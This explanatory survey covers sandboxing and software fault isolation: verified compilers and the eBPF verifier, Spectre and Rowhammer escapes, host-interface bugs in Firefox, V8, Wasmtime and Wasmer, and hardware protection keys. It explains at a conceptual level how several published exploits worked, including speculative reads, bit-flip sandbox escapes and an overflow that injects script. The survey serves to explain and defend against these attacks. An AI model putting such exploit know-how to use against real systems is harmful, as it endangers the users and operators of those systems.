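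VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues built Crocus, the first tool for checking these rules. It covered WebAssembly's integer operations on ARM64, reproduced three known bugs and found two new ones. A later tool, Arrival, also covers memory accesses and floating-point arithmetic. McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues used it to prove 10,807 paths through the ARM64 rules correct (*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, 2025). They derived 93% of their descriptions of machine instructions automatically from Arm's specification, whereas earlier projects had mostly written them by hand.

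Arrival also found a bug in code that Crocus had wrongly passed. Dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number, so the program should stop with an error. The compiled code tried to detect this case by subtracting 1 from the first number and checking for overflow, which in 8 bits happens only for −128. But it did the subtraction in 32 bits, where −128 − 1 is −129 and nothing overflows, so the program carried on with a wrong result. Detecting the mistake required following 12 rules in a row and modeling the processor's overflow flag exactly. WebAssembly has no 8-bit arithmetic, so the bug did not endanger its sandbox, but it could affect other languages that use Cranelift.

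The critical ARM64 bug that language models found in April 2026 was in one of these rules. It had entered Cranelift with Wasmtime 32.0.0, and the researchers had not updated their model for that version. The Bytecode Alliance reports that the verification flagged the bug once they did. Running the verification on every change could have caught the bug before the release. In its April announcement, the project still listed Cranelift's formal verification among its existing security measures.

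A plan to fix this already existed. In January, Jang asked in *The new rule verifier* (2026) whether Arrival would become part of Wasmtime, and Alexa VanHattum replied that the team was working on adding it that spring. In April, the project promised to speed up that work.

Even an up-to-date model would leave much of the compiler unproved. The flaws of October and December 2026 involved how Cranelift numbers intermediate values and stores jump distances, and they appear to lie outside the rules that Arrival checks. Winch, which had the other critical bug in April, is a separate program.

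### Agni

Agni checks the part of the eBPF verifier that works out which values a register can hold. As Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues explain in *Verifying the Verifier*, Agni avoids Cranelift's problem by generating its formulas directly from the kernel's C code, so the formulas change when the code does.

For each eBPF operation, Agni uses a solver to check whether a real result could fall outside the range that the verifier computes. For example, if the verifier has limited one register to between 0 and 7 and another to between 0 and 3, its range for their sum must include everything from 0 to 10. The solver covers all possible ranges and all values in them at once. If it finds a result outside the verifier's range, Agni tries to build an eBPF program that demonstrates the error.

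At first this was too slow for regular use, and it became slower as the verifier grew. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Agni* give the solver's running time as 2.5 hours for Linux 4.14, 36 hours for 5.19 and several weeks for 6.4. For versions 6.5 to 6.8 it did not finish. The developers then split the problem into smaller parts, which cut the time to minutes in most cases, according to the talk's summary on the conference website (2024). This let them run Agni regularly on new kernels, including the development version of eBPF. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* says the tool is now part of the kernel's continuous integration, the tests that run automatically as developers change the code.

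Agni covers only part of the verifier. Its developers reported to the kernel's mailing list, in *Verifying eBPF range analysis on v6.8*, that the range analysis in Linux 6.8 was sound, and noted that they had considered no other part. A proof about ranges can't catch a missing pointer type, as in CVE-2022-23222, or a mistake in pruning. CVE-2026-31413, which became public after Agni was added to the kernel's tests, involved an error in how the verifier split one path into two. A check of single operations may not include that step.

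### What stays in the trusted base

Native Client's history gives a rough idea of how much a proof like RockSalt's can prevent. Of the six ways researchers had found by 2012 for a module to take control of its process, the proof would have ruled out two, the call through memory and the two-byte jumps. Both were mistakes in the 32-bit validator's code. The direction flag and the reused code memory were faults in the trusted runtime, which the theorem assumes is correct.

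The other two affected only the 64-bit version, which RockSalt doesn't cover. A 64-bit proof in the same style might have caught the mistake about bsf and bsr, because RockSalt's model can treat an undefined result as any value. It would have missed the problem with Windows exceptions unless someone had included the operating system's behaviour in the model.

A proof therefore removes the checker's own code from the trusted base, but not the description of the machine. That description may be longer than the checker, as Appel's group found. It is easier to trust if many people use it, and both Arrival and the proof about Lightweight Fault Isolation rely on the specification that Arm publishes. That specification covers only what instructions do to registers and memory, not the traces that speculative execution leaves in the cache.

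## Do the processor's side effects undo the isolation?

Reading a value from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. If the next step depends on that value, a modern processor saves its registers, guesses which way the program will go and runs ahead instead of waiting. If the guess was wrong, it restores the registers and takes the correct path. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a wrong guess can reveal secret data. Processor designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because they don't change the program's results.

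Suppose a program compares an index with the length of a 100-byte array before reading from the array. The index is 5,000, but the length hasn't arrived from memory yet. The check has always passed before, so the processor predicts it will pass again. It reads a byte far outside the array and uses that byte to choose another location to read. When the length arrives, the processor discards both results. But the second location is now in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, so the next read from it is quicker. Anyone who can measure that difference can work out which location was read, and therefore the value of the byte.

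Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness in Intel and AMD processors and in ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the browser process running it.

### Why a correct checker misses it

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), by Google engineers who worked on Chrome's V8 engine, distinguishes the state a program can see, such as its registers and memory, from the processor's hidden state, such as which data is in the cache. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state, and a processor counts as correct if the visible state is right.

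A checker models only the processor's visible state. In that state, the program above never reads byte 5,000, so the checker is correct to accept it. The proofs about WebAssembly's type system and Native Client's validator also remain true, because they describe a machine that runs one instruction after another, without guesses or a cache. Adding guesses and a cache to the model would be difficult because manufacturers keep much of the processor's design secret.

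A processor's wrong guess can't change the visible state, so Spectre lets an attacker read data but not alter it. A false acceptance by the checker is usually worse, because it may allow writes as well. But reading alone can expose every password and key in the process. Mcilroy and colleagues extracted more than 10 bytes a second from JavaScript with only a coarse clock. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte encryption key is stored can read it in about three seconds.

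Making the clock coarser doesn't solve the problem, because McIlroy and colleagues show that a program can enlarge a tiny timing difference until even a coarse clock can detect it.

### Branches and masks

A bounds check is usually a comparison and a conditional branch, and the processor can predict the branch's outcome and continue before the comparison finishes. A mask is ordinary arithmetic on the address, and the read normally can't start until the processor has calculated that address, so a wrong branch prediction doesn't skip the mask. Wahbe and colleagues chose masks for speed, so the masks' resistance to Spectre was accidental.

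Masks don't protect against every kind of wrong guess. *SoK: Practical Foundations for Software Spectre Defenses* (2021) notes that a processor can mispredict either where the program goes next or how data moves through it:

| What the processor gets wrong | Comparison and branch | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a condition is true (variant 1) | Fails | Holds |
| Where an indirect jump or a return goes (variant 2 and related attacks) | Fails if the processor lands after the check | Fails if the processor lands after the mask |
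| Whether a read depends on an earlier write (variant 4) | Can fail, because the program may compare an outdated value | Can fail if the program stores the masked address in memory and reads an outdated one back |

Native Client's bundles don't prevent the failures in the second row because they restrict only the jumps a program actually makes. The processor may predict a jump to an address the program could never reach, even one in the middle of an instruction.

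Guard regions work well against variant 1, because they need no branch. An ordinary WebAssembly address can't reach past the reserved range, and the unmapped part of that range holds no data to leak. But an indirect call still needs a comparison to check that its index is within the function table. In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) made a processor guess the result of that comparison wrongly and briefly run a host function the module had no permission to call.

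Writes that the processor makes on a wrong guess need protection too, even though it later discards them. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (Kiriansky and Waldspurger, 2018) describes how a processor can guess that a write will pass its bounds check and temporarily perform it before the check finishes. If that write replaces a return address, the processor may then temporarily run code at an address the attacker chose.

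### Browsers move sites into separate processes

Mcilroy and colleagues tried several defences in V8 and measured how much they slowed it down. All the figures except the last are for Octane, a JavaScript benchmark:

| Defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, which makes the processor wait | 2.8 times |
| Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence the processor won't guess at | 1.5 times |
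| Masking array indices | 10% |
| Masking every read that depends on an earlier check | 19% |
| Masking every WebAssembly memory access | 10–20% |

None of these defences covers every variant. Variant 4, in the group's words, "defeats everything we could think of", and the only remedies they knew of were new settings and instructions from the chip makers. Masks were also easy to lose, because they change nothing when the processor guesses correctly. An optimisation that one engineer added to V8's compiler removed some of them as useless. The browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection as well.

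Chrome versions 64 to 67 included some of these defences. Google then switched to site isolation, which Firefox also uses. It puts pages from different sites in separate processes so that the hardware keeps their memory apart. Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that, on the processors of the time, no programming language or checker could keep one program's data secret from another program in the same process.

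Native Client had already left reads unconfined and relied on separate processes instead. After Spectre, browsers had to assume that JavaScript and WebAssembly code could also read all of its process's memory.

Separate processes are not a complete defence, because they can share the parts of the processor that make the guesses. Disselkoen and colleagues point out that one process can influence those guesses to make another leak its own data. This attack is harder because the attacker has to find suitable code in the victim's program instead of writing it.

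### eBPF follows the wrong guesses

The kernel can't move an eBPF program into a separate process, because the program's purpose is to run inside the kernel. The verifier therefore also examines paths that the program could take only after a wrong guess. Gerhorst (2025), in *Fall back to nospec for Spectre v1*, gives an example much like this one, where A and B are always true:

```
   if A goto end
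   f()
   if B goto end
   unsafe()
end: exit
```

A real run goes straight to the end. But if the processor wrongly predicts that A is false, it starts to run f(), and a second misprediction takes it to unsafe(). The verifier follows both mispredictions and applies its usual rules to the code it reaches.

Until 2025, the verifier rejected a program if it found a forbidden access on such a path, which made the false rejections described earlier more common. The Spectre defences affected between 31% and 54% of 844 programs from popular open-source projects. Users who needed one of those programs had to turn the defences off, which left the whole system exposed.

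Gerhorst's change, which Linux adopted in June 2025, uses the approach of VeriFence, a 2024 design. If f() would be unsafe after a wrong guess, the verifier now inserts a barrier before the call and accepts the program. The barrier makes the processor finish testing A before continuing, so the verifier can also stop following the wrongly guessed path there. Putting barriers only where they are needed should slow programs far less than putting one at every branch, as Google tried in V8.

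Rejecting a program worked on every kind of processor, but a barrier works only if the just-in-time compiler turns it into a real instruction. Gerhorst acknowledged that the MIPS compiler doesn't do this, so the change may have weakened protection on those processors. He considered this acceptable because Linux turns eBPF off for ordinary users by default.

The change also made the verifier more complicated. In September 2025, syzbot traced an internal verifier warning to the change (*WARNING in maybe_exit_scc*, 2025).

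Linux defends separately against variant 4 by inserting a barrier after certain writes to the stack. Gui (2026), in *Fix stack slot index for Spectre v4 nospec checks*, found that the verifier sometimes left out a barrier that was needed. It numbered the bytes of an eight-byte stack slot differently when recording a write than when deciding whether the write needed a barrier. If a program set the lower half of a slot to zero and then wrote to the upper half, the verifier could check the wrong half and leave out the second barrier.

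Gui reported no working attack, and the kernel's patch-tracking bot (2026) recorded within a week that Starovoitov had applied the fix. Like several older verifier bugs, this one arose because two parts of the code treated the same thing differently. It affected programs loaded with CAP_BPF but without CAP_PERFMON, the privilege to monitor system-wide performance, so the defences still matter on machines where ordinary users can't load eBPF programs.

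### Many customers in one process

Edge providers have more reason than browsers to keep programs in the same process. Disselkoen and colleagues report that providers such as Fastly and Cloudflare ran many customers' programs in a single process, which could hold thousands of WebAssembly modules. A new sandbox starts quickly, and switching between sandboxes adds little overhead. Using separate processes would lose much of that advantage.

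A hostile customer could use Spectre to read outside its own sandbox, to make another customer's module leak data, or to make the host leak data. Disselkoen and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on code compiled by Lucet, Fastly's former compiler. They gave their test modules precise clocks and control over the cache, which WebAssembly doesn't normally offer, but they argue that an attacker could do without both. They could reproduce only one of the three attacks on a newer Intel chip.

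The Swivel defence makes the compiler produce straight-line blocks of code. Every jump or call ends a block, and each block masks its own memory addresses instead of relying on a check in an earlier one. A reserved register always holds the starting address of the module's linear memory. If the processor guesses the wrong block, it still runs code that is safe by itself.

Swivel must also keep the processor from landing in the middle of a block. Its software version keeps return addresses on a separate stack and clears the processor's record of past indirect jumps when execution enters or leaves a sandbox. A second version uses Intel hardware features for some of this.

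These measures keep a module inside its own sandbox. To stop it from influencing guesses in other sandboxes, each version offers a choice. The cheaper option puts each sandbox's code at a random address, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. The stricter option changes how the code handles every conditional branch. Disselkoen and colleagues compared all four combinations with unprotected Lucet:

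| | Average slowdown, SPEC 2006 benchmarks | HTML pages per second | JPEG images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 4,810 | 38.2 |
| Software, random addresses | 3.4% | 803 | 36.9 |
| Software, strict | 47.3% | 2,900 | 26.4 |
| Hardware-assisted, random addresses | 2.6% | 898 | 37.0 |
| Hardware-assisted, strict | 96.3% | 3,500 | 27.5 |

Randomizing addresses barely slows long calculations, such as re-encoding an image. But Swivel has to copy the module's code to a new place for each request, and when the request only fills in an HTML template, the copying takes most of the time. On that task, the server handled only about a sixth as many requests. Many edge programs do similarly short jobs, so the benchmark averages understate how much this option would slow them.

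All four versions were much faster than putting a barrier at the start of every block, which made the benchmarks take 4.3 times as long. However, when one sandbox attacks another, the strict hardware-assisted version stops only leaks through the data cache. The other three require the operator to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

Wasmtime's *Security* documentation page lists narrower defences. Wasmtime protects the bounds checks on function tables and on the br_table branch instruction. Its default memory settings use guard regions instead of bounds checks on linear memory, so the processor has no such checks to bypass by predicting their outcome. Where Wasmtime does need a linear memory check, it adds a conditional move. Chris Fallin's *Implement Spectre mitigations* (2022) explains that this instruction selects a harmless address if the check fails,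 and that the processor doesn't predict its outcome.

These defences don't stop the processor from guessing the wrong destination for an indirect jump. Fallin later proposed monitoring how often each module causes wrong guesses. A module that exceeded a set quota would switch to a second copy of its code that contains barriers, while the others kept running at full speed. Another developer objected that a module could still leak data slowly while staying within its quota. Fallin replied that the operator could set the quota based on how fast a leak they would tolerate. He tried the code swap in a small test program, but the documentation doesn't list it among Wasmtime's defences.

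A provider that runs strangers' modules in one Wasmtime process is therefore better protected when the processor guesses wrong about a bounds check than when it guesses wrong about a jump. If one customer's secrets are valuable enough, a separate process for that customer is probably still worth the overhead.

### Checked code that changes by itself

Another physical effect, called Rowhammer, affected Native Client before Spectre. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, repeatedly reading one row could disturb neighbouring rows until a bit changed. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) found this effect in some of the laptops they tested and used it to escape from Native Client's 64-bit sandbox.

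A changed bit could make a safe instruction unsafe, even though the validator had checked the code correctly and Native Client never let a module write to it. In a masked jump, for example, a single bit can determine which register holds the destination. If that bit changes, the program masks one register and jumps through another, which may hold any address. Seaborn and Dullien's program could exploit 13% of the possible single-bit changes to such a jump. A module could read its own code to check whether a useful change had occurred.

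Rowhammer changes data, whereas Spectre only reveals it. The validator's proof assumed that code stays the same after it is checked, and Rowhammer broke that assumption. The same fault also let an ordinary Linux program, with no checker involved, gain control of all the machine's memory.

Google responded by changing the validator to reject CLFLUSH, an instruction that removes data from the cache. Without it, most repeated reads come from the cache and don't reach the memory chip. The fix was easy because the validator already inspected code before it ran. Linux couldn't forbid the instruction in ordinary programs, because the processor let any program use it and nothing checked the code first.

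The ban removed the easiest way to cause the fault but didn't fix the memory chips. Seaborn and Dullien listed other instructions that might have the same effect, and thought even ordinary reads might cause the fault if done in the right pattern. A validator couldn't ban ordinary reads, since almost every program needs them.

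## What harm can confined code still do through its permitted interface?

A checker establishes where confined code can write and jump, but not that the code's results are correct or safe for the host to use. Suppose a browser runs an image decoder in a sandbox and sets aside 40,000 bytes of its own memory for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, at four bytes per pixel. An attacker uses a malformed image to take control of the decoder and makes it report the picture's length as 60,000 bytes. If the browser copies that many bytes out of the sandbox, the last 20,000, which the attacker chose, overwrite whatever comes after the space set aside for the picture. Confining the decoder's writes to the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the browser does the copying.

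A better checker wouldn't help, because every instruction in the decoder obeyed the policy. The browser has to check the length before using it.

### Mistakes at the boundary

Firefox's developers originally trusted the browser's media libraries, so they wrote the code that calls those libraries without such checks. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, describe the mistakes they made while moving several of the libraries into sandboxes. They found many of these mistakes only after building a tool to help.

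Lengths and pointers cause the most obvious trouble. The JPEG library, for example, can pass Firefox the number of input bytes to skip. If that number is too large and Firefox doesn't compare it with the amount of input left, Firefox's reading position moves outside the buffer. A false pointer is worse, because Firefox may write to the address it contains. Pointers also need translating, since a WebAssembly address has 32 bits and a Firefox address usually has 64. A developer who misses one pointer in a nested data structure may create a vulnerability.

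A host can also check a length incorrectly. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues give an example from Native Client's runtime, which let a module copy data into shared memory at a chosen offset. The runtime added the offset to the length and refused the request if the sum exceeded the size of the shared memory. If both are 32-bit numbers, an offset of 4,294,967,000 and a length of 1,000 wrap around at 2^32 to give 704. The request passes the check, and the copy starts far outside the shared memory.

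Other mistakes depend on timing. The JPEG decoder keeps the current row number in memory it shares with Firefox. Firefox checks that the row is inside the picture, then reads the number again to work out where to put the pixels. A second thread in the sandbox can change the number between the two reads, a bug known as a double fetch.

Confined code can also do harm by making a permitted call at the wrong time. When decoding fails, the JPEG library calls an error handler in Firefox, which jumps back to a previously saved point in Firefox's code. If a hostile library calls the handler before Firefox has saved that point, Firefox jumps to whatever address is in the memory where it would have been stored. A simple list of permitted calls can't prevent this because it doesn't restrict when each call can be made.

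Finally, a host may use its own authority to do something for the guest that the guest has no right to do. Wasmer, a WebAssembly runtime, has a function that deletes a directory for a module. Johnson and colleagues found that the function checked the path the module supplied and computed a safe version of it, then passed the original path to the operating system. A module could therefore delete directories outside its own area. Wasmer's developers had applied the same check correctly in eight other functions.

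### Tainted data in Firefox

Narayan and colleagues built RLBox, a C++ library that makes the compiler look for missing checks. It gives every value that comes out of a sandbox a type that marks it as tainted. Firefox can copy a tainted number or add to it, but the result is also tainted. If a developer uses a tainted value to choose a branch, or passes it to a function that expects an ordinary number, the program doesn't compile.

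In simplified form, the code for the decoder with the false length looks like this:

```
tainted<int> n = sandbox_invoke(decoder, decode_image);
copy_pixels(n);               // the compiler rejects this line
int size = n.verify([](int v) {
    return (v >= 0 && v <= 40000) ? v : 0;
});
copy_pixels(size);            // the compiler accepts this one
```

The developer has to write the test in the middle, and the compiler ensures there is one. A value in shared memory needs a different function, which copies the value into Firefox's own memory before testing it, so that the sandbox can't change it afterwards. If Firefox reads a value in many places, the developer can freeze it. RLBox then keeps a private copy and confirms at each use that the original still matches.

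RLBox handles pointers mostly by itself. It translates them between the two formats and checks that each tainted pointer points into the sandbox. It also keeps Firefox's own pointers from the library, because an attacker could use them to learn where things are in Firefox's memory. A library can call only the Firefox functions that a developer has registered, and the developer can withdraw a function when it is no longer safe to call.

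Narayan and colleagues isolated six libraries that decode images, video and audio or decompress web pages. RLBox inserted 138 pointer checks automatically and identified 100 places where a developer had to test a value. Many places needed the same test, so 35 distinct tests of a few lines each were enough. Isolating a library took a little over two days on average. Writing the tests was the hardest part, because the developer has to know which values make sense.

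#### What a careless test lets through

RLBox cannot check whether a developer's test is correct. Suppose a developer checks the row number against the picture's height, which also comes from the decoder. An attacker who wants to write to row 5,000 of a 100-row picture can set the height to 6,000, and the test passes. It is safer to check the resulting address against the size of the buffer, which Firefox chose. Narayan and colleagues assume that the developers' tests are correct. RLBox also has a function that removes the taint without a test, for use during a gradual conversion or where any value is harmless.

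Pixels are harmless in this sense, because any byte is a valid colour. A hostile image decoder can still display the wrong picture, and length checks wouldn't detect this. Wrong output is much more dangerous from zlib, which decompresses web pages, because a hostile zlib could add a script to a page and still return well-formed HTML. In the experiment, Narayan and colleagues therefore gave each combination of library, website and content type its own sandbox, so that a malicious image from one site couldn't affect another site's scripts.

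#### What Firefox adopted

The experimental version built its sandboxes with Native Client's tools. Pages loaded about 3% more slowly, and peak memory use rose by 25%, although Firefox could free most of the extra memory once it had decoded the content. Putting the libraries in separate processes slowed page loading by 13%.

The released version of RLBox uses WebAssembly and was first applied in 2020 to Graphite, a library for drawing certain fonts. Graphite's code ran 85% slower in the sandbox, but Narayan and colleagues judged that users wouldn't notice, because in practice the network and heavy media slow pages down, not fonts. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced RLBox for all the platforms Firefox supports. The prototype had compiled WebAssembly with Cranelift, but Mozilla decided that a second code generator added too much complexity. Firefox's build system now translates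 each library to WebAssembly, then back to C, and compiles the result with the ordinary compiler.

Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, part of Firefox's developer documentation, lists six isolated libraries: Graphite and WOFF2 (fonts), Ogg (audio and video files), Hunspell (spelling), Expat (XML) and SoundTouch (changes to the speed or pitch of sound). The JPEG, PNG and video decoders from the experiment aren't on the list.

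### Feeding V8 false values

A JavaScript engine is harder to separate from the browser than a font library is. Google's V8 sandbox confines the JavaScript heap, but a lot of trusted code outside the sandbox reads values from that heap. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* describes SbxBrk, a tool that searches this trusted code for missing checks.

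The fuzzer SbxBrk assumes, as V8's designers do, that the attacker already controls the sandboxed heap. It modifies the compilers that build V8, and V8's own code generator, to add a call before every instruction that might read from that heap. While V8 runs an ordinary JavaScript file, these calls let SbxBrk flip some bits in a value just before trusted code reads it, whereas a typical fuzzer gives V8 unusual JavaScript programs. If flipping the bits makes V8 run code that it hasn't run before, SbxBrk keeps the change and builds on it.

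For comparison, the researchers extended Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript fuzzer, so that the programs it generates could also overwrite the heap. They ran each tool ten times, for three days per run, with 384 copies in parallel. Fuzzilli found one bug that could corrupt memory outside the sandbox, and SbxBrk found that one and five more. Including other runs, SbxBrk found 19 in total. V8's developers fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates. The comparison slightly favors SbxBrk, since the researchers describe their extension of Fuzzilli as unsophisticated, but it shows that randomly corrupting the heap wasn't enough to find most of these bugs.

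One of the 19 was a double fetch in the code that sorts arrays of numbers. V8 read the array's length, then separately read its size in bytes to allocate a temporary copy outside the sandbox. If each element takes up one byte and an attacker's second thread cuts the length from 1,000 to 10 between the two reads, V8 allocates 10 bytes but sorts 1,000, overwriting trusted memory.

Another bug existed only in some builds. V8 stored an index in the sandboxed heap and used it a moment later to choose where to write. An optimising compiler will probably keep the index in a register, but unoptimised code reads it back from the heap, where an attacker may have changed it. Switching between two versions of the same compiler, about six months apart, changed the number of reads generated for 2.84% of the V8 source lines that read memory. A developer therefore can't always tell from the source code which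 values an attacker can change, and a compiler update may introduce a bug into code that nobody has edited.

### Invalid strings in Wasmtime

WebAssembly modules written in different languages may store text differently. Wasmtime can convert a string as it passes it from one module to another, so the runtime itself has to read one module's memory and write to the other's. Three of the flaws that Wasmtime's developers found with language models and announced in April 2026 were in this code. One could make the conversion read past the end of the memory it should have used, and another could make it write out of bounds or crash. The third made the host stop when a module supplied a UTF-16 string, which uses two-byte units, at a misaligned address.

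The project rated all three bugs as moderate. Its developers had a fuzzer for strings, but the Bytecode Alliance explains that the fuzzer only checked whether valid strings arrived correctly. Invalid strings were covered only by a few hand-written tests. Fuzzing them could conceivably have exposed all three bugs. The developers now want their fuzzers to confirm that invalid programs stop as they should, though they have found this much harder to test than correct behaviour.

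### Permissions for files and networks

Outside a browser, a module often needs to read files or use the network. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions for this. The host gives each module a directory, and the module may open only files inside it. A proposed extension for networking adds a list of addresses the module may connect to.

These rules are hard to enforce. If a module's directory is /sbx, the path ../secret.txt leads out of it. The path evil/data.json might also lead out if evil is a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. The runtime has to follow such links exactly as the operating system would, and the details vary between system calls.

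Johnson and colleagues wrote a runtime called WaVe and proved that it enforces the policy, which they put in one file of 43 lines. Another 567 lines describe what each system call on Linux and macOS may do, such as write a certain number of bytes at a certain address or open a certain path. An automatic verifier called Prusti checks the runtime's 45 WASI functions. The runtime compiles only if Prusti can prove that every system call these functions make obeys the policy, whatever arguments a module passes.

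For files, WaVe first replaces all symbolic links with the locations they lead to. It then counts levels along the path, starting at zero in the module's directory, adding one for each step down and subtracting one for each step up. The count must never fall below zero. Checking only the final count would miss a path like ../foo, which ends at zero but leaves the directory on the way. With Wasmer's mistake in the code, this proof would have failed, because only the checked version of the path is guaranteed to stay inside the directory.

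WaVe has about 7,300 lines of code, of which 1,357 must be trusted, along with Prusti and the operating system. Its calls were faster than Wasmtime's in all seven applications that Johnson and colleagues tested, partly because they kept the code simple enough to verify. The proof applies only when each sandbox runs a single thread and no other process interferes. Another process could still replace a file with a symbolic link after WaVe checks the path and before the operating system opens it.

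The proof also cannot make up for a policy that grants too much access. A module with access to a customer's records and to one approved server can send all the records to that server without breaking any of WaVe's rules.

### eBPF's helper functions

An eBPF program affects the rest of the kernel mainly through helper functions, which look up map entries, copy kernel data or send records to a monitoring tool. Much of this interface is in the runtime code that accounted for two thirds of eBPF's known defects. The verifier checks which helpers a program calls and whether their arguments are valid, but it doesn't check whether the program uses them as the programmer intended. *Comparing Security in eBPF and WebAssembly* (Dejaeghere, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2023) suggested, as future work, a security model for eBPF's access to such functions.

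Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, looked for mistakes in programs that the verifier accepts. Their system uses a language model to translate an eBPF program from C to Rust, then tries to prove that both versions behave identically. If they don't, either the translation is wrong or the original has a bug that Rust's rules don't allow. The system proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent and exposed bugs in nine real programs, including these:

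| Program | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bashreadline, which records shell commands | Sends an 84-byte record after filling in only part of it | Leaks kernel addresses |
| filetop, which shows file activity | Copies 4,096 bytes for a file name that is usually much shorter | Leaks nearby kernel memory, including addresses |
| biosnoop and biostacks, which trace disk activity | Pass the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of a name (16 bytes) | Cut names short |
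| BMC, which caches Memcached data | Returns the number 2, which means "pass" at one hook but "drop" at the one it uses | Drops packets it meant to pass |
| Katran, a load balancer | Has = where it needs ==, so it assigns a value instead of comparing | Overwrites a field in its own statistics |

In bashreadline, the record has a four-byte process number and 80 bytes for the command. If a user types "ls", the helper writes two letters and a zero byte, and the other 77 bytes keep whatever was on the stack before. The program then sends all 84 bytes. The verifier can reject reads of unwritten stack memory, but Linux deliberately allows them for programs with CAP_PERFMON, which tracing tools need.

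With filetop, the verifier can confirm that the destination has room for 4,096 bytes, but it can't detect that the file name ends after 12. In both cases the leaked addresses let Dasu and colleagues work out where Linux had placed the kernel in memory. Linux randomizes this location each time it starts, to make other attacks harder. The leak alone doesn't give anyone control of the kernel, and an attacker would presumably also need access to the tracing tool's data.

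Rust can prevent several of these mistakes before the program reaches the verifier. Its compiler rejects a record with missing fields, and the Rust library that Dasu and colleagues use includes a helper's possible failure in the helper's return type. They also forbid translations that ignore this result, and they fixed 137 unchecked results across the 115 programs. As with RLBox, the types force the programmer to handle a value that C would have let through. Developers have since fixed eight of the nine programs. The fix for BMC is still awaiting review because the project has been inactive since 2021.

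### Memory errors inside a module

A module can also do harm when its author is honest and its host interface works correctly. A buffer overflow in C code still corrupts the program's own data after the code is compiled to WebAssembly. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) showed that such an overflow can be easier to exploit in WebAssembly than in a native program.

An operating system can make parts of an ordinary program's memory read-only and leave unmapped gaps between others. A WebAssembly module's linear memory is a single block, and the module can write anywhere in it. An overflow on the stack may therefore run into the heap, or into text that the programmer declared constant. Ordinary compilers also add code that places a secret value on the stack and stops the program if an overflow changes it. The WebAssembly compilers that Lehmann and colleagues examined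 didn't do this. An overflow can't change return addresses, but attackers can often achieve their aim by changing data.

They demonstrated this with a web page that converts images using an old version of libpng, an image library with a known overflow:

1. The page prepares a piece of HTML in linear memory that will display the converted image.
2. A malicious image makes libpng write past the end of a buffer on the stack. The overflow reaches the heap and replaces the HTML with a script.
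3. The module passes the text to document.write, a browser function that adds it to the page.
4. The browser runs the attacker's script with the page's own privileges.

The module never left its sandbox, and the page had allowed it to call document.write. Lehmann and colleagues also used a module in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, to run shell commands, and one in Wasmtime to write to a file of their choice.

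A host can limit this damage by offering narrower functions. For instance, an attacker can't insert a script into a page that accepts only pixels from the module. *Cage Hardware Accelerated Safe WebAssembly* (2025) describes a system that tries to catch the memory errors themselves, using a feature of Arm processors to protect individual pieces of data on a module's stack and heap.

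## Can hardware do the confining instead?

Processors already confine programs. The operating system gives each process its own list of the memory pages it may use, and the processor checks every access against that list. In Tan's comparison, this adds no time to individual instructions but makes switching between processes slow, whereas software fault isolation slows many instructions a little but makes switching fast. Chip makers and researchers have tried several ways to combine full-speed instructions with fast switching.

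### Segments

A segment is a stretch of memory with a starting address and a limit. On a 32-bit x86 processor, every address a program uses is an offset into a segment. The processor stops the program if the offset exceeds the limit, and otherwise adds the starting address. Native Client's 32-bit modules therefore needed masks only for their jumps.

Popular operating systems made little use of segments, so AMD removed the limit check when it designed the 64-bit version of x86. Sehr and colleagues at Google considered replacing segments with page protection. They would still have needed masks for jumps, and each of a module's threads would have had to change its page permissions whenever it entered or left the sandbox. They rejected the idea without building it and went back to masks.

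Two segment registers, fs and gs, survive in 64-bit mode, but they only add a starting address. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Segue & ColorGuard*, found a use for gs in WebAssembly. A compiler often needs two instructions to read linear memory:

```
mov ebx, ebx
mov r10, [rax + rbx]
```

The first clears the upper half of the index, and the second adds the start of linear memory, which rax holds. If gs holds the start instead, one instruction does both jobs:

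```
mov r10, gs:[ebx]
```

Guard regions still have to replace the missing limit check. In Firefox, a font-rendering test took 264 milliseconds without a sandbox, 356 with an ordinary WebAssembly sandbox and 287 with Segue. But in Intel's WAMR runtime, Segue made two small benchmarks 36% and 49% slower, because it changed the code into a form that one of the compiler's other optimisations couldn't handle.

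### Protection keys bring back the checker

Memory protection keys label each page of a process's memory with a number from 0 to 15. A register called PKRU holds two bits for each label, one that blocks all access and one that blocks writing. The processor checks these bits on every access with no added overhead. Intel has offered the feature since its Skylake server chips and AMD since Zen 3, according to *Unlimited Lives* (2022).

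A program changes its permissions with an instruction called WRPKRU, which doesn't involve the kernel and takes between 11 and 260 processor cycles. But any code in the process can run that instruction, including the code that the labels are meant to confine, so a hostile library could grant itself access to everything.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, therefore combined the keys with a code scanner. ERIM divides a process into a trusted part, such as the functions that handle a web server's encryption keys, and an untrusted part, which is everything else. The untrusted part can reach the trusted one only through a short piece of code called a call gate:

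1. A WRPKRU instruction opens the trusted memory.
2. The gate goes straight to a fixed entry point in the trusted code.
3. When that code finishes, a second WRPKRU closes the memory again.
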